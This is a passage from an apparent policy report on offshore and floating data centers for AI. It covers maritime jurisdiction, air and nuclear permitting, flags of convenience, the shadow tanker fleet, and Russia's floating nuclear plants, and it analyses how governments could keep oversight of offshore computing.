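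On the high seas, the main limits come from MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships. Its sixth annex restricts sulfur in fuel, which hardly matters for natural gas, and NOx from engines. The NOx rules limit emissions per kilowatt-hour, but they don't cap a vessel's total emissions or require a review of whether its power plant should exist. They apply to piston engines but not to gas turbines, so a ship carrying turbines like those at Southaven would face no MARPOL limit on their NOx.

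Even where the limits apply, they are lenient by the standards of a power plant on land. In the special control area off most of the US and Canadian coasts, new engines may emit about 2 to 3.4 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, depending on their speed. At the strictest of these limits, an offshore site that used 1.1 GW all year could emit about 21,000 tons of NOx, 50 times what Mississippi's permit allows for a slightly larger plant. Outside such control areas, the limits are about four times looser. Modern gas engines can emit less, but MARPOL would not require them to.

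### Power without exhaust

Wind turbines, wave machines and reactors burn nothing, so they normally need no major-source air permit to operate. Backup diesel generators may need a small permit, and building an offshore wind farm can require a larger one. But these permits contain little information about the computers and would rarely provide a way to shut them down.

Air permits would still give regulators some control over a site that burns gas for only part of its power, but less than if it ran entirely on gas. If a 1.1 GW site got a tenth of its energy from gas turbines as clean as the permitted ones in Southaven, it would emit only about 40 tons of NOx a year. The owner could accept a cap on running hours and stay well below the major-source threshold. Air regulators have less control over a data center when its power supply is cleaner. Panthalassa's drifting wave units would need no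 air permit for their power, and a reactor barge would need a nuclear licence instead.

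## Which state has authority over a data center at sea?

A data center within 12 nautical miles of land is under the coastal state's law almost as fully as one on shore. If it is anchored 12 to 200 nautical miles out, the coastal state very likely still controls it. A unit that drifts on the high seas is mainly under the law of the state that registered it, and owners can often choose that state. The owner's home government can still regulate the company, which is probably the strongest control anyone has over the drifting units now under development.

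Most of these rules come from the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States never joined it. But even non-members generally follow it, and most of its provisions count as customary law, according to Hutchins's (2021) law review article on wind and wave power on the high seas.

### From the harbor to the high seas

Rivers and harbors are internal waters, where a state has the same sovereignty as on land. It can require a permit for a floating data center, send inspectors aboard and order the owner to shut it down. It can also set conditions that foreign ships must meet to enter its ports.

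The coastal state is sovereign in the territorial sea too, but foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through it. Passage must be "continuous and expeditious", and ships may stop or anchor only as part of ordinary navigation or in an emergency. A data center anchored five miles out is not passing through, so it cannot rely on this right. A ship that ran computing jobs for customers while crossing might also lose the right, because the convention excludes activities with no direct bearing on passage.

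In the EEZ, the coastal state's authority depends on the type of facility and what it does. Article 56 gives the coastal state the rights to energy from the water, currents and winds. Article 60 gives it the exclusive right to authorize and regulate installations built for economic purposes, and to apply its customs, health and safety laws to them. A fixed data center therefore needs the coastal state's permission even if it runs on imported gas. Ships keep their freedom of navigation and remain mostly under their flag state's authority.

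That difference decided a criminal case in Finland. Prosecutors accused officers of the *Eagle S*, a tanker registered in the Cook Islands, of damaging subsea cables in Finland's EEZ by dragging its anchor. The officers denied wrongdoing. A Helsinki court ruled in 2025 that it had no jurisdiction, and prosecutors appealed. Two shipping lawyers told Lloyd's List that courts elsewhere would have to reach the same conclusion as the Helsinki court.

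On the high seas, Article 87 lets every state sail ships and build installations, with due regard for other users. Article 92 puts a ship under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, and Article 94 requires that state to keep a register, have its ships surveyed and make sure they have qualified officers. Other states may board a ship only in a few situations, such as when it appears to have no nationality.

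| Location | Who may permit it | Who may inspect it | Who may close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port or river | Coastal state | Coastal state, and flag state if it is a ship | Coastal state |
| Territorial sea, anchored | Coastal state | Coastal state, and flag state if it is a ship | Coastal state |
| EEZ, fixed or moored | Coastal state | Coastal state | Coastal state |
| EEZ, moving ship | Flag state, plus coastal state if it harvests wind or wave energy | Mainly flag state | Mainly flag state |
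| High seas | Flag state, or the state that launched it | The same state | The same state |

### Ship, installation or drifting device

The convention defines neither "ship" nor "installation". Finland and Denmark settled a case before the International Court of Justice could decide whether floating oil rigs are ships. In practice, according to Hutchins, owners register rigs as vessels for the journey, and authorities treat them as installations once they are in place. Hutchins would also treat floating wind and wave machines as installations once they are permanently anchored or connected to a grid.

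The book chapter *Floating Nuclear Power Plants, Nonproliferation Norms, and the Law of the Sea* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reactors on barges. The coastal state is responsible for a plant fixed in its EEZ, whatever flag the plant flies. The flag state is responsible for a plant that is not fixed and counts as a ship, and the state that launched a floating device is responsible for that device.

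It hardly matters whether the moored barges that Samsung and Mousterian plan in Texas count as ships or structures, because they would sit in a river, where US and Texas law apply to both. The owner could tow a barge abroad, but would then need a new mooring, a new power supply and another government's permission.

Aikido's wind platform floats, but it would probably count as an installation rather than a ship because it is moored. Even if a court classified it as a ship, the coastal state would control the right to generate power from the wind. Mocean's moored wave units would need the coastal state's consent for the same reasons.

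A gas-burning barge anchored in the EEZ is a harder case because it takes no energy from the sea. Its owner might register it as a ship and claim freedom of navigation. That argument would weaken the longer the barge stayed in one place, and would be very weak if a cable connected it to shore. Under Article 59, states should rely on equity to settle conflicts over rights that the convention does not assign, so an owner would have little certainty before investing.

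Authority is least settled for Panthalassa's drifting units. Inside an EEZ, the coastal state could object that they take energy from its waves, whether or not they are ships. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *Compute on the High Seas* (2026) describes self-propelled units that work hundreds of miles from any coast. An EEZ ends about 230 statute miles out, so many of the units could be beyond it.

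There they would probably count as ships, although Article 94 requires every ship to have a master and officers, and these units have no crew. *Is the Captain a Code* (Opinio Juris, 2026) points out that the convention assumes the flag state exercises its control through the master. If a court decided that a crewless unit was not a ship, the approach in *Floating Nuclear Power Plants* would put it under the state that launched it, which would be the United States for a unit launched from Washington State.

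Scholars also dispute which state controls an installation anchored beyond the EEZ. The continental shelf, the shallower seabed that extends from a coast, sometimes continues past 200 nautical miles, and Article 80 applies the EEZ rules on installations to it with any necessary changes. The legal scholars Nicholas Lund and Kieran Dwyer take this to mean that the nearest coastal state controls energy installations on the high seas. Hutchins answers that this would defeat every state's freedom to build there, and that only the safety and navigation rules carry over. Lund and Dwyer's reading is reasonable for an installation anchored to a state's own shelf, but Hutchins is more persuasive about the deep ocean floor, where no state has a shelf.

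No reading of the convention puts a company beyond the authority of every state. *Floating Sovereign Tech Island Paradises* (McDonough Monroy, 2023) examines a proposal for AI barges that would declare themselves sovereign nations. The supposed developer, Del Complex, was an art project, but the legal analysis also applies to real barges. A barge would be under the authority of the state that registered or deployed it. If it had no nationality, it would have no flag state to protect it, and any state's warships could board it. States are very unlikely to recognize a barge as a country. None has recognized Sealand, the old British sea fort whose occupiers declared independence in the 1960s.

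### Permits for a US project

The United States has no single permit for a data center at sea. A barge in a river or harbor needs approval from the Army Corps of Engineers, which regulates structures in navigable waters. It also needs a Clean Water Act permit to discharge warm water, and regulators can require intakes that protect fish. The state may own the riverbed and charge for a lease. On the coast, a state can object to a federal permit that conflicts with its coastal management plan, although the commerce secretary can override the objection.

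State waters usually extend three nautical miles from shore, but about nine off Texas and Florida's Gulf coast. Beyond state waters, the Interior Department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management leases the seabed for wind farms. President Trump halted new wind leasing in January 2025. Under that policy, a developer without an existing lease would have little chance of building a wind-powered data center in federal waters.

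Wave and tidal plants need a licence from FERC, and in federal waters they also need a seabed lease. TechSpot reports that DeepGreen Holdings, a Massachusetts company, has applied for federal permits to study tidal-powered data centers on the seabed off Eastport, Maine, and in Alaska's Cook Inlet. A FERC preliminary permit, the usual first step for a tidal project, gives a developer priority for a site during its studies but does not allow construction.

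A moored barge that brought its own fuel might not need a seabed lease and might also fall outside the offshore air-quality rules. The Army Corps of Engineers would probably still have authority over it, since a federal appeals court held in 2005 that the agency's offshore powers are not limited to oil and gas structures. The Coast Guard regulates lighting, marking and vessel safety, and federal agencies must consider whales and other protected species before they issue permits.

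The authorities learn from these permits where a facility is, how large it is and how it gets its power. They can refuse a site that blocks shipping or harms fish, and they can act against an owner who breaks the conditions. None of the permits is designed to show what the computers are doing. A unit beyond the EEZ would need fewer permits, although an American operator would still have to register the vessel and arrange licensed radio links.

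### What a company's home government can do

International law allows a state to regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they operate. Congress could therefore require American companies to report large training runs, including those on foreign-flagged ships. Courts could enforce the law against a company's money, offices and staff in the United States.

The US government could easily order Panthalassa to act without sending a ship, because the company's headquarters and factory are both in the United States. Panthalassa's only link to shore is through SpaceX's Starlink satellites, according to Construction Digital's *US Start-up Raises US$140m for Wave-Powered Data Centres*, so the government could also give orders to SpaceX, another American company.

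Offshore pirate radio is a useful precedent. In the 1960s, stations broadcast pop music to Britain from ships and old forts outside its territorial waters. A 1967 law made it a crime for British citizens to run the stations, supply them or advertise on them, and most had closed by the day it took effect. Radio Caroline carried on with supplies from the Netherlands, which did not ban such stations until 1974.

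Article 109 of the Law of the Sea convention lets several states prosecute unauthorized broadcasters, including the flag state, the broadcaster's home state and any state that can receive the signal. But it covers only radio and television for the general public, so a data center that answered private requests would fall outside it. Governments would need a new agreement to get similar powers over AI computing.

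A company could try to avoid its home government's authority by operating through a foreign subsidiary. Congress could prevent this for American companies by applying its laws to their foreign subsidiaries, as some US sanctions on Cuba and Iran already do. It would have much less control over a foreign company with foreign investors, although US export rules might still cover the company's chips.

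### Flags of convenience

An open registry, which critics call a flag of convenience, accepts ships whose owners have few other ties to the country. The owner typically sets up a local company or appoints a local agent, submits ownership and survey documents, and pays a fee. Owners like the low taxes and the freedom to hire foreign crews. The three largest open registries, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, account for more than 40% of the world's shipping by tonnage.

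The convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define one. A 1986 treaty that would have defined it never came into force. In 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration. A government that suspects poor oversight may report the ship to the flag state, which must then investigate. The ship keeps its nationality even if the flag state does little.

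Oversight varies widely among open registries. The better ones use established classification societies to survey their ships, as most traditional maritime countries do. Hutchins argues that others compete through cheap registration, loose environmental rules and weak enforcement, and that fees give them a reason to register as many installations as possible. The US government can influence some registries more easily than their names suggest, because companies on US soil administer them, as the pseudonymous blogger Beefeater Fella (2026) describes in *The Shadow Fleet*.

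Even a diligent registry would probably not oversee AI, because a flag state's international duties cover ship safety, crews and pollution. If the state has no domestic law on training AI models, its surveyors have no reason to check what the computers are used for.

Port inspections partly make up for weak enforcement by flag states. Port officials can check a visiting foreign ship against international standards and detain it if it is unsafe, but they cannot inspect one that stays at sea. Panthalassa's units would have to come back occasionally. Its chief executive described them returning on their own to have their equipment replaced (TBPN Digest, *Panthalassa is building ocean-based energy platforms to power distributed AI compute*, 2025). The country they returned to could inspect them or make port access conditional on reporting.

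### The tanker shadow fleet

The best-known current example of owners taking advantage of weak maritime oversight is the shadow fleet, the tankers that carry sanctioned oil, mostly from Russia and Iran. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) defines the term more broadly, to include ships engaged in illegal operations to evade sanctions or safety rules, or to avoid insurance costs.

Estimates of the shadow fleet's size depend on which tankers are counted. KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) found that 184 of the 285 tankers that carried Russian oil in October 2026 were shadow tankers, and 93% of those 184 were more than 15 years old. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) gives a worldwide estimate of about 1,000 shadow tankers, or 15% to 20% of all tankers.

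Some of these ships have no valid registration. The IMO's database listed 587 vessels with false flags in November 2026, up from 529 in April, and nearly 40 countries had reported misuse of their flags (Schuler, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*, 2026). The IMO also warned of fake registries with their own websites and forged documents. FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026) reports that the data company Kpler, which uses a different method, counted 354 ships at risk of using false flags in October, up from 157 in November 2025.

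In the Russian trade, however, the number of falsely flagged shadow vessels fell from 120 to 48 in a year, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026). The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) attributes the drop to European detentions, as The Maritime Executive's *CREA* reports. Many owners have moved their ships to Russia's own registry instead. CREA counted 107 tankers that switched between January 2025 and June 2026, most of them already under sanctions, according to The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched* (2026). By October, Russian-flagged ships carried 44% of the shadow fleet's Russian oil.

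Other tankers move between small registries. KSE Institute found that 41 tankers had carried Russian oil under Equatorial Guinea's flag since December 2025. Twenty had switched from the flag of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and 12 had already changed flags again.

Insurance is another weakness. In October, 78 of the 184 shadow tankers had Russian insurance, and 70 of those were under sanctions, which could make it hard for a foreign victim to collect. The *Caroline Bezengi*, a tanker built in 2001, ran aground off Oman with 800,000 barrels of Russian crude. Its registered owner had already dissolved, and by September no insurer had come forward to pay for a cleanup that could cost $200 million to $500 million. Some coastal states now ask even passing ships for their insurance certificates, according to the National Maritime Foundation's *Statelessness and Maritime Law Enforcement in International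 Law*.

### How well the comparison fits a data center

Hundreds of large vessels in the shadow fleet have operated for years despite sanctions and poor paperwork, but the business depends on ships that their owners can afford to lose. At $80 a barrel, the *Caroline Bezengi*'s cargo would have been worth $64 million, probably more than the ship. At the costs and chip density of recent land sites, a 50 MW data barge would hold about 24,000 chips worth roughly $850 million. Few lenders would finance such a barge without reliable insurance and a secure registration.

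A buyer can also replace one barrel of oil with another of the same grade, and once a refinery has mixed a cargo with other crude, its origin is hard to prove. Advanced AI chips, by contrast, come from very few suppliers, who know their direct customers and can often identify individual units. Smugglers do get chips past export controls, but a large barge would need thousands of chips and then a steady supply of spare parts.

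A tanker can deliver its cargo and disappear into ordinary traffic, whereas a moored data center stays in one place and a drifting one moves slowly. A data center also loses value quickly if nobody can reach it to upgrade the hardware, because a new generation of AI chips arrives every two to three years, according to the investment firm Konvoy. Older chips can still do useful work, but an old data center would be at a much greater disadvantage against its competitors than an old tanker.

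Most businesses would also hesitate to send private data to a barge with a doubtful flag and an unknown owner, though an AI developer that used the barge only for its own training would not need outside customers. A satellite company could also cut the barge's connection.

A tanker has to bring its oil to a port, where officials can inspect it, but the owner of a data center at sea could more easily avoid inspection by sending a finished model ashore by satellite or carrying it on a few drives.

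A false flag would be a poor choice for such an expensive vessel, because it gives foreign warships grounds to board. More plausibly, a government would knowingly register the data center and protect it, as the tankers that moved to Russia's registry suggest. But that government could usually host the computers on its own land, where power and repairs would be easier to arrange.

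## What have Akademik Lomonosov and its successors shown about floating nuclear power?

Russia's *Akademik Lomonosov*, the only floating nuclear power plant in operation, has supplied the Arctic port of Pevek since December 2019, which shows that reactors on a barge can power a remote place for years. But the plant took 13 years to build instead of the planned four, cost about four times the original estimate, and has produced only a third of the electricity it could have. Its successors should produce more power for the money, though the first is still in a shipyard. The plant is also a poor model for anyone who wants to run computers outside government control, because the Russian state owns it, fuels it and governs the water it floats in.

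### Two American attempts

The US Army ran the first floating nuclear plant, a 10 MW reactor on a Second World War cargo ship renamed *Sturgis*, which supplied the Panama Canal Zone from 1968 to 1976. This history comes from Izmaylov (2025), in *Facilitating Global Deployment of Floating Nuclear Power Plants*, an industry report with several contributors from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation.

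A much larger American plan never produced a working plant. In 1969 the New Jersey utility PSE&G needed sites for new reactors, but the state's rivers could not supply enough cooling water, so it chose a site in the ocean near Atlantic City. Offshore Power Systems would build the plants at a factory in Jacksonville, Florida, and deliver them along the East Coast. But growth in peak electricity demand fell from 8% to 2.8% during the 1970s, and the project ended in 1978, according to Environmental History Now's *The Return to Offshore* (2026). Companies that now want to mass-produce reactor barges for data centers run the same risk, since a factory needs many orders to make its plants cheap and demand can change before the first one is ready.

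### From St Petersburg to Pevek

*Akademik Lomonosov* is a barge 144 metres long and 30 metres wide, with no engine. It carries two KLT-40S reactors, derived from Russian icebreaker reactors, and each generates 35 MW of electricity. The plant uses some of this itself, leaving 64 MW for customers. With a PUE of 1.1 and the Abilene building's ratio of chips to power, that would run about 28,000 chips. The barge has living quarters for a crew of about 70 and storage for fresh fuel, spent fuel and other radioactive waste, according to *Akademik Lomonosov*, a profile by NTI, an American nuclear security group.

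Construction of the Akademik Lomonosov began in 2007 at a yard in Severodvinsk and moved to the Baltic Shipyard in St Petersburg the next year. The 2006 estimate was 9 billion rubles. By 2015 the cost had reached 37 billion, or about $700 million, according to Power Magazine's *Russia Sees Floating Nuclear Power Plant Costs Balloon*. That is $10,000 per kilowatt, about three and a half times IRENA's average for building offshore wind.

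Some of the money went into work on land, because a floating plant needs a sheltered berth, a security perimeter, and equipment to send heat and power ashore. Bellona (2015), an environmental group that has criticized the project from the start, found that the works at Pevek could not go ahead without federal funds, with about 5 billion rubles still to come. The barge could not be used until the harbor was ready.

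Rosatom originally planned to fuel and test Akademik Lomonosov's reactors in St Petersburg, about two kilometres from the Hermitage Museum, then tow the barge through the Baltic and around Norway with irradiated fuel aboard. After residents protested and the Norwegian government objected, Rosatom agreed in 2017 to fuel the reactors in Murmansk instead. Tugs took the empty barge there in 2018, and workers loaded the fuel and started the reactors that November. In August 2019 the barge left on a 5,000 km tow to Pevek with its fuel aboard (The Moscow Times, *Russia's First Floating Nuclear Power Plant Sets Sail in Arctic*, 2019).

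Akademik Lomonosov heats the town of Pevek and supplies power to the Chaun-Bilibino grid, which has no link to the rest of Russia's network. This is fairly close to off-grid supply in engineering terms, but not at all in legal terms. A Rosatom subsidiary owns and operates the plant in a Russian harbor under Russian law, and the state regulates what customers pay. Its seven years at Pevek therefore provide good evidence about machinery and cost, but hardly any about how much a private owner could do with a reactor farther offshore.

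### How well has it run?

The figures below combine the two reactors' records from the World Nuclear Association's *Akademik Lomonosov 1* and *Akademik Lomonosov 2*. "Available" means the share of maximum output that the reactors could produce, regardless of demand.

| Year | Electricity supplied | Share of maximum output | Share available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 116 GWh | 22% | 84% |
| 2021 | 176 GWh | 31% | 86% |
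| 2022 | 160 GWh | 28% | 48% |
| 2023 | 196 GWh | 35% | 44% |
| 2024 | 222 GWh | 39% | 63% |

Low demand explains much of the poor output, especially in the early years. In 2021 the second reactor was available for 87% of the year but ran for only about a quarter of it. Pevek has fewer than 5,000 people, and the Bilibino nuclear plant was still supplying the same region. *Akademik Lomonosov*'s output has probably risen since Bilibino's last reactor shut at the end of 2025. www1.ru's *Preparing to shut down the Bilibino NPP* (2025) forecast that the floating plant would then cover more than 90% of the region's needs.

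Availability is the more important number for a data center, which would want full power all the time. Akademik Lomonosov's availability averaged about 63% from 2020 to 2024, while American reactors on land typically produce more than 90% of their maximum output. At 63%, the 1.1 GW offshore site described earlier would need about 25 of the 70 MW barges in the ABS concept, compared with 18 at 90%.

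Refuelling accounts for part of the lost time. Reactors on land usually replace some of their fuel every 12 to 18 months. A KLT-40S runs for about three years, then stops while workers replace the whole core. Workers refuelled one reactor in 2023 and the other in late 2024, and fuel for the next refuelling reached Pevek in the summer of 2026, according to The Barents Observer's *New batch of uranium fuel shipped along Russia's Northern Sea Route*. One reactor normally keeps running while the other is down for maintenance, so the town still has power, but a data center sized for both reactors would lose half its power for weeks or months.

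The electricity has also been expensive. *Five Nuclear “Titanics” in One Bay* (2026), by Arctida, a group opposed to the project, reports that a surcharge supporting Chukotka's power supply rose by 3.6 billion rubles in 2020 to pay for the plant. That is about 31 rubles, or $0.43, for each kilowatt-hour the plant supplied that year, well above the $0.27 that Newkirk and colleagues estimate for nearly continuous solar power in West Texas. The same sum would be about half as much per kilowatt-hour at the plant's 2024 output. Other Arctic plants may be a fairer comparison, and Arctida acknowledges that capacity at the old, tiny Bilibino plant cost nearly twice as much per megawatt.

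No serious accident at *Akademik Lomonosov* has become public. In World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant*, Rosatom says that 13 reviewers from the World Association of Nuclear Operators found fewer things to improve than in 2022. But the association keeps its reviews confidential and the team came from the association's Moscow office, so outsiders have to rely on Rosatom's account. The record is also short, with two reactors running for seven years, or 14 reactor-years. A design that averaged one serious accident every 50 reactor-years would still have about a three-in-four chance of running that long without one. Decades of experience with similar reactors on icebreakers are more reassuring, although a barge that stores spent fuel in a harbor for years has some risks of its own. Critics worry that storms could stir up silt and clog the cooling intakes. In a war, the owner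 could tow the plant away if there was time, but until then it would be an obvious target.

### Four barges for a copper mine

Rosatom's next floating plants will power the Baimskaya copper and gold mine, about 400 km inland from Pevek. Three barges moored at Cape Nagloynyn, on the same coast as Pevek, will supply the roughly 300 MW the mine needs, and a fourth will replace whichever one is being refuelled or repaired.

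Each barge will have two RITM-200 reactors, the type on Russia's newest icebreakers, and deliver about 105 MW, 50% more than *Akademik Lomonosov*, from a hull of almost the same size. Arctida puts the cost of all four at more than 140 billion rubles in 2020 prices. At 35 billion each, a barge would cost about as much as *Akademik Lomonosov* did. If the budget holds, building a series does help, since each megawatt would be about a third cheaper even before adjusting for inflation.

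The schedule has already slipped. Russian yards were too busy to build the hulls, so Rosatom ordered them from Wison, a Chinese shipbuilder, which laid the first keel in August 2022. That hull was due at the end of 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Construction starts on Russia's next floating nuclear power plant*, but it reached St Petersburg in March 2026. Rosatom's machinery division finished the first reactor for that hull in May and the second by late September, according to World Nuclear News' *Second reactor manufactured for floating nuclear plant* (2026). Three more hulls are to come from China.

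Under the original contract, the first two plants were due at Cape Nagloynyn in early 2027. Late 2027 is still possible for the first one, according to The Barents Observer's *It remains unclear whether reactors will be fuelled before being towed*, but Rosatom's chief executive, Alexey Likhachev, expects the first deliveries in 2028 or 2029 and all four by 2031. On these dates, the first barge would take five to seven years from keel to operation, far less than the 13 years Akademik Lomonosov took. But data center developers in Virginia want to avoid a grid queue of up to seven years, and a barge on this schedule would hardly get them running any sooner.

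The 2017 dispute over fuelling may return. Rosatom has not said whether it will load the new reactors in St Petersburg and tow them past Norway with fuel aboard. Dmitry Gorchakov, a nuclear adviser at Bellona, told The Barents Observer that it probably will, as it did with four recent icebreakers. Fresh uranium fuel is fairly safe to move, so the main concern is whether Rosatom runs the reactors first, which would make the fuel highly radioactive. Norway probably has no legal power to stop a tow that stays outside its territorial sea. In 2017 it prevented a fuelled tow through diplomacy, helped by protesters in St Petersburg. Since then, Russia has silenced most of its environmental groups, and the two governments have stopped practical cooperation on nuclear safety.

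A barge also needs a shipyard for major repairs. No yard along Russia's Arctic sea route can dock one, so Rosatom plans to start building a €700 million shipyard in Murmansk in 2027 (Nilsen, 2026, *Rosatom to begin construction of €700 million shipyard in Murmansk in 2027*).

Based on these figures, a 1.1 GW AI data center would need roughly 15 barges, with 11 running and one spare for every three. At 35 billion rubles each, they would cost around $7 billion at 2020 exchange rates, much less than the $22 billion or so for the offshore wind farm and its batteries described earlier. That advantage would disappear if costs quadrupled again. The barges would also need 30 RITM-200 reactors, more than Rosatom has built or started so far. By September 2026 it had completed 15 and had 13 under construction, many of them for icebreakers, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom considers Murmansk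 site focused on floating power plant construction* (2026).

### Orders and expressions of interest

Likhachev has said there will be "dozens" of floating plants, but the firm demand so far is Russian. RIA Novosti (2026) reported that on November 30, 2026, Likhachev announced a state order for a mobile fleet of five, four to generate power and one as a substitute. The television channel Zvezda (2026) gives the fleet's capacity as 420 MW. It is unclear whether any of the barges for Cape Nagloynyn count toward this order.

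Indonesia is closest to becoming a foreign customer. Rosatom has signed an agreement with an Indonesian company to build two floating units with a combined 200 MW for the north of Halmahera island, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). The agreement may not be a firm purchase, since Nilsen reported as late as October 20 that Rosatom had no contract for a floating plant abroad. Brazil, Argentina, Malaysia and Cuba have only held talks, and in Brunei's case Likhachev has spoken only of interest. None of the announced customers is a data center.

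### Designs from other companies

Outside Russia, no floating nuclear plant is close to operation. China General Nuclear, a state-owned company, planned to have a demonstration reactor at sea by 2020 but missed that date. China's main contribution so far is the hulls for Rosatom.

Saltfoss Energy, a Danish company, is designing barges with molten-salt reactors. Newcleo, a European developer of lead-cooled reactors, leads a consortium that in August 2026 announced plans for a floating plant. Core Power, in London, also has a floating design, but its new partnership with the US Maritime Administration is about rules and technology for nuclear-powered cargo ships. All three are developing reactor types with little or no commercial history, so they face more uncertainty than Rosatom did with its icebreaker reactors. They also lack settled rules, which ATLAS, a new International Atomic Energy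 Agency (IAEA) initiative, is meant to help provide.

Bluecore Energy is the most explicit about data centers. It was founded in January 2026 and has raised $10 million. It is working with the Port of Long Beach, which signed an agreement with the Trump administration that summer to develop small reactors. The company wants to put 10 MW light-water reactors on barges, possibly miles offshore with a cable to land. A gigawatt site would need more than a hundred of them. California has restricted new nuclear plants since 1976, and the port's chief executive calls the technology "years away" in *Offshore nuclear barges could power ports and data centers* (Blum, 2026).

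The most detailed published design for a barge with both reactors and computers is from ABS, the classification society. The barge is 172 metres long and 50 metres wide, with two reactors at each end and three levels of servers between them. Thick double walls shield the servers and staff from radiation. The cooling system, which Nautilus developed for its Stockton barge, allows about 52 MW of IT load, enough for some 41,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The barge could run with or without power from shore.

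The ABS study is useful mainly for showing that the parts fit together on a hull. The reactors and servers would release up to 200 MW of heat. Keeping the surrounding water within 2°C of its normal temperature would take a flow of about 24 cubic metres per second, which limits the barge to places with a good current. ABS rates the maturity of the reactor technology as "low", assumes that a nuclear regulator has licensed the reactors, and did not analyze security or environmental effects.

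### Who controls an exported barge?

A company or country that bought a reactor barge could avoid the local electric utility and much of the work of building a nuclear industry. Izmaylov presents this as a major attraction for countries new to nuclear power. The supplier can build and fuel the plant in its own country, then handle major repairs and waste at its own yards.

A customer with a RITM reactor would depend on Rosatom, or on a replacement supplier that does not yet exist, to make its fuel, repair its reactors and take away its spent fuel. Vladimir Slivyak of the Russian group Ecodefense argues in Arctida's article that Russia subsidizes nuclear exports to turn this dependence into political influence. Slivyak has long opposed nuclear power, but Russia does have the incentive he describes.

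How quickly a supplier could cut off power depends mostly on who runs the reactors. Withholding fuel would take effect slowly, since a barge with a fresh core could run for about three years, whereas a gas-powered site would stop within weeks of its last tanker. But if the supplier provides the crew, its government could order them to shut down the reactors the same day. Contracts under which the supplier builds, operates and takes back the plant would give that government the most control.

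The host country would also keep its authority, because a barge moored in its harbor or EEZ needs its permission. Two governments could therefore normally stop an exported barge. Neither would necessarily care how the customer trained its AI models, and a supplier eager for sales might avoid asking.

Foreign governments have the least control when one state is supplier, host and operator, as Russia is at Pevek. Russia could put a data center beside one of its own barges without another government's approval, provided it could get the chips. An American AI company would find it very hard to buy the same plant because Atomflot, the Rosatom subsidiary due to own and operate the Cape Nagloynyn barges, is under heavy Western sanctions. The American company would probably have to wait for one of the designs that nobody has built yet.

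## Who must license a reactor that powers a data center?

In the United States, a company needs a licence for a reactor even if it is off the grid, because the Atomic Energy Act, the main federal law on civilian nuclear power, applies to the reactor wherever its electricity goes. The law firm Orrick's *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026) explains that a commercial reactor's licence must come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency. The Energy Department and the military can authorize some reactors themselves, and the Trump administration wants them to do so more often. At sea, the country where a reactor operates would normally license it, but no country or agency is clearly responsible for approving the reactor's journey there with fuel aboard.

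### What the NRC has to approve

A developer can ask the NRC to approve a reactor design before choosing a site. This step is optional, but it saves later projects from reopening the same technical questions.

Most developers of new reactor types have used the two-step process in Part 50 of the NRC's regulations. A construction permit lets the company build the plant, and an operating licence lets it load fuel and start the reactor. Part 52 combines the two steps in one licence. The NRC wrote both sets of rules largely for big water-cooled reactors, and many newer designs do not fit them well, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

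A third option, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026 (Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026)). It is open to any type of reactor, focuses on the safety results a plant must achieve, and has fewer rules about specific equipment. Security requirements vary with the plant's risk. Some developers called earlier drafts unusable, but NRC officials think the final version fixes many of the problems and expect approvals to take about 18 months, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*.

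The people at the controls must pass an NRC examination to get their own licences. NRC inspectors check the plant during construction and for as long as it runs. States cannot regulate radiation safety, but they can block a plant for other reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's restrictions on new reactors because the state had justified them on economic grounds.

### Reactors intended for data centers

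No small modular reactor operates commercially in the United States yet, according to *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site* (Udinmwen, 2026). One of the designs furthest along is the Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor of about 80 MW from X-energy, a company that Amazon backs. Energy Northwest, a public power agency, wants to build up to 12 of them, totaling 960 MW, near Richland, Washington. Amazon has a right to buy power from the first 320 MW of the project, called Cascade. But as of November 30, 2026, the NRC had no permit application for it, according to *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (Voltgrid News, 2026).

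The best guide to how long Cascade might take is Long Mott, a plant of four Xe-100s that would supply a Dow chemical complex in Texas. X-energy began talking to the NRC about the design in 2018. Dow's subsidiary applied for a construction permit on March 31, 2025, and the NRC accepted the application for review on May 12. The NRC's outside safety advisers held an open meeting on it in September 2026 (NRC, *ACRS New Reactors Subcommittee*, 2026). The NRC issued the permit on November 9, 2026, the first for this type of reactor in nearly 60 years (Patel, *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase*, 2026). The process took just over 19 months from filing and just under 18 months from acceptance.

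Dow still needs an operating licence and does not expect to make a final investment decision before 2028, according to Utility Dive. If Energy Northwest applied in January 2027 and its review took as long as Long Mott's, it would get a construction permit around August 2028. It would then have to build the plant and get an operating licence, so Amazon is unlikely to get power from Cascade before the 2030s.

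Hermes 2, a reactor that Kairos Power plans to build in Tennessee, is further along in licensing than Cascade. Kairos got its construction permit in November 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. Google has agreed to use the plant's output for data centers, but the power will reach them over the public grid.

NANO Nuclear also wants data center customers. It is starting with a small research reactor at the University of Illinois that would produce 45 MW of heat, or perhaps 15 MW of electricity. It plans to apply for an operating licence in 2028 and load fuel in 2029 or 2030, but its agreements with data center developers are non-binding (Voltgrid News' *NANO Nuclear KRONOS* (2026)).

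### The Energy Department and the military

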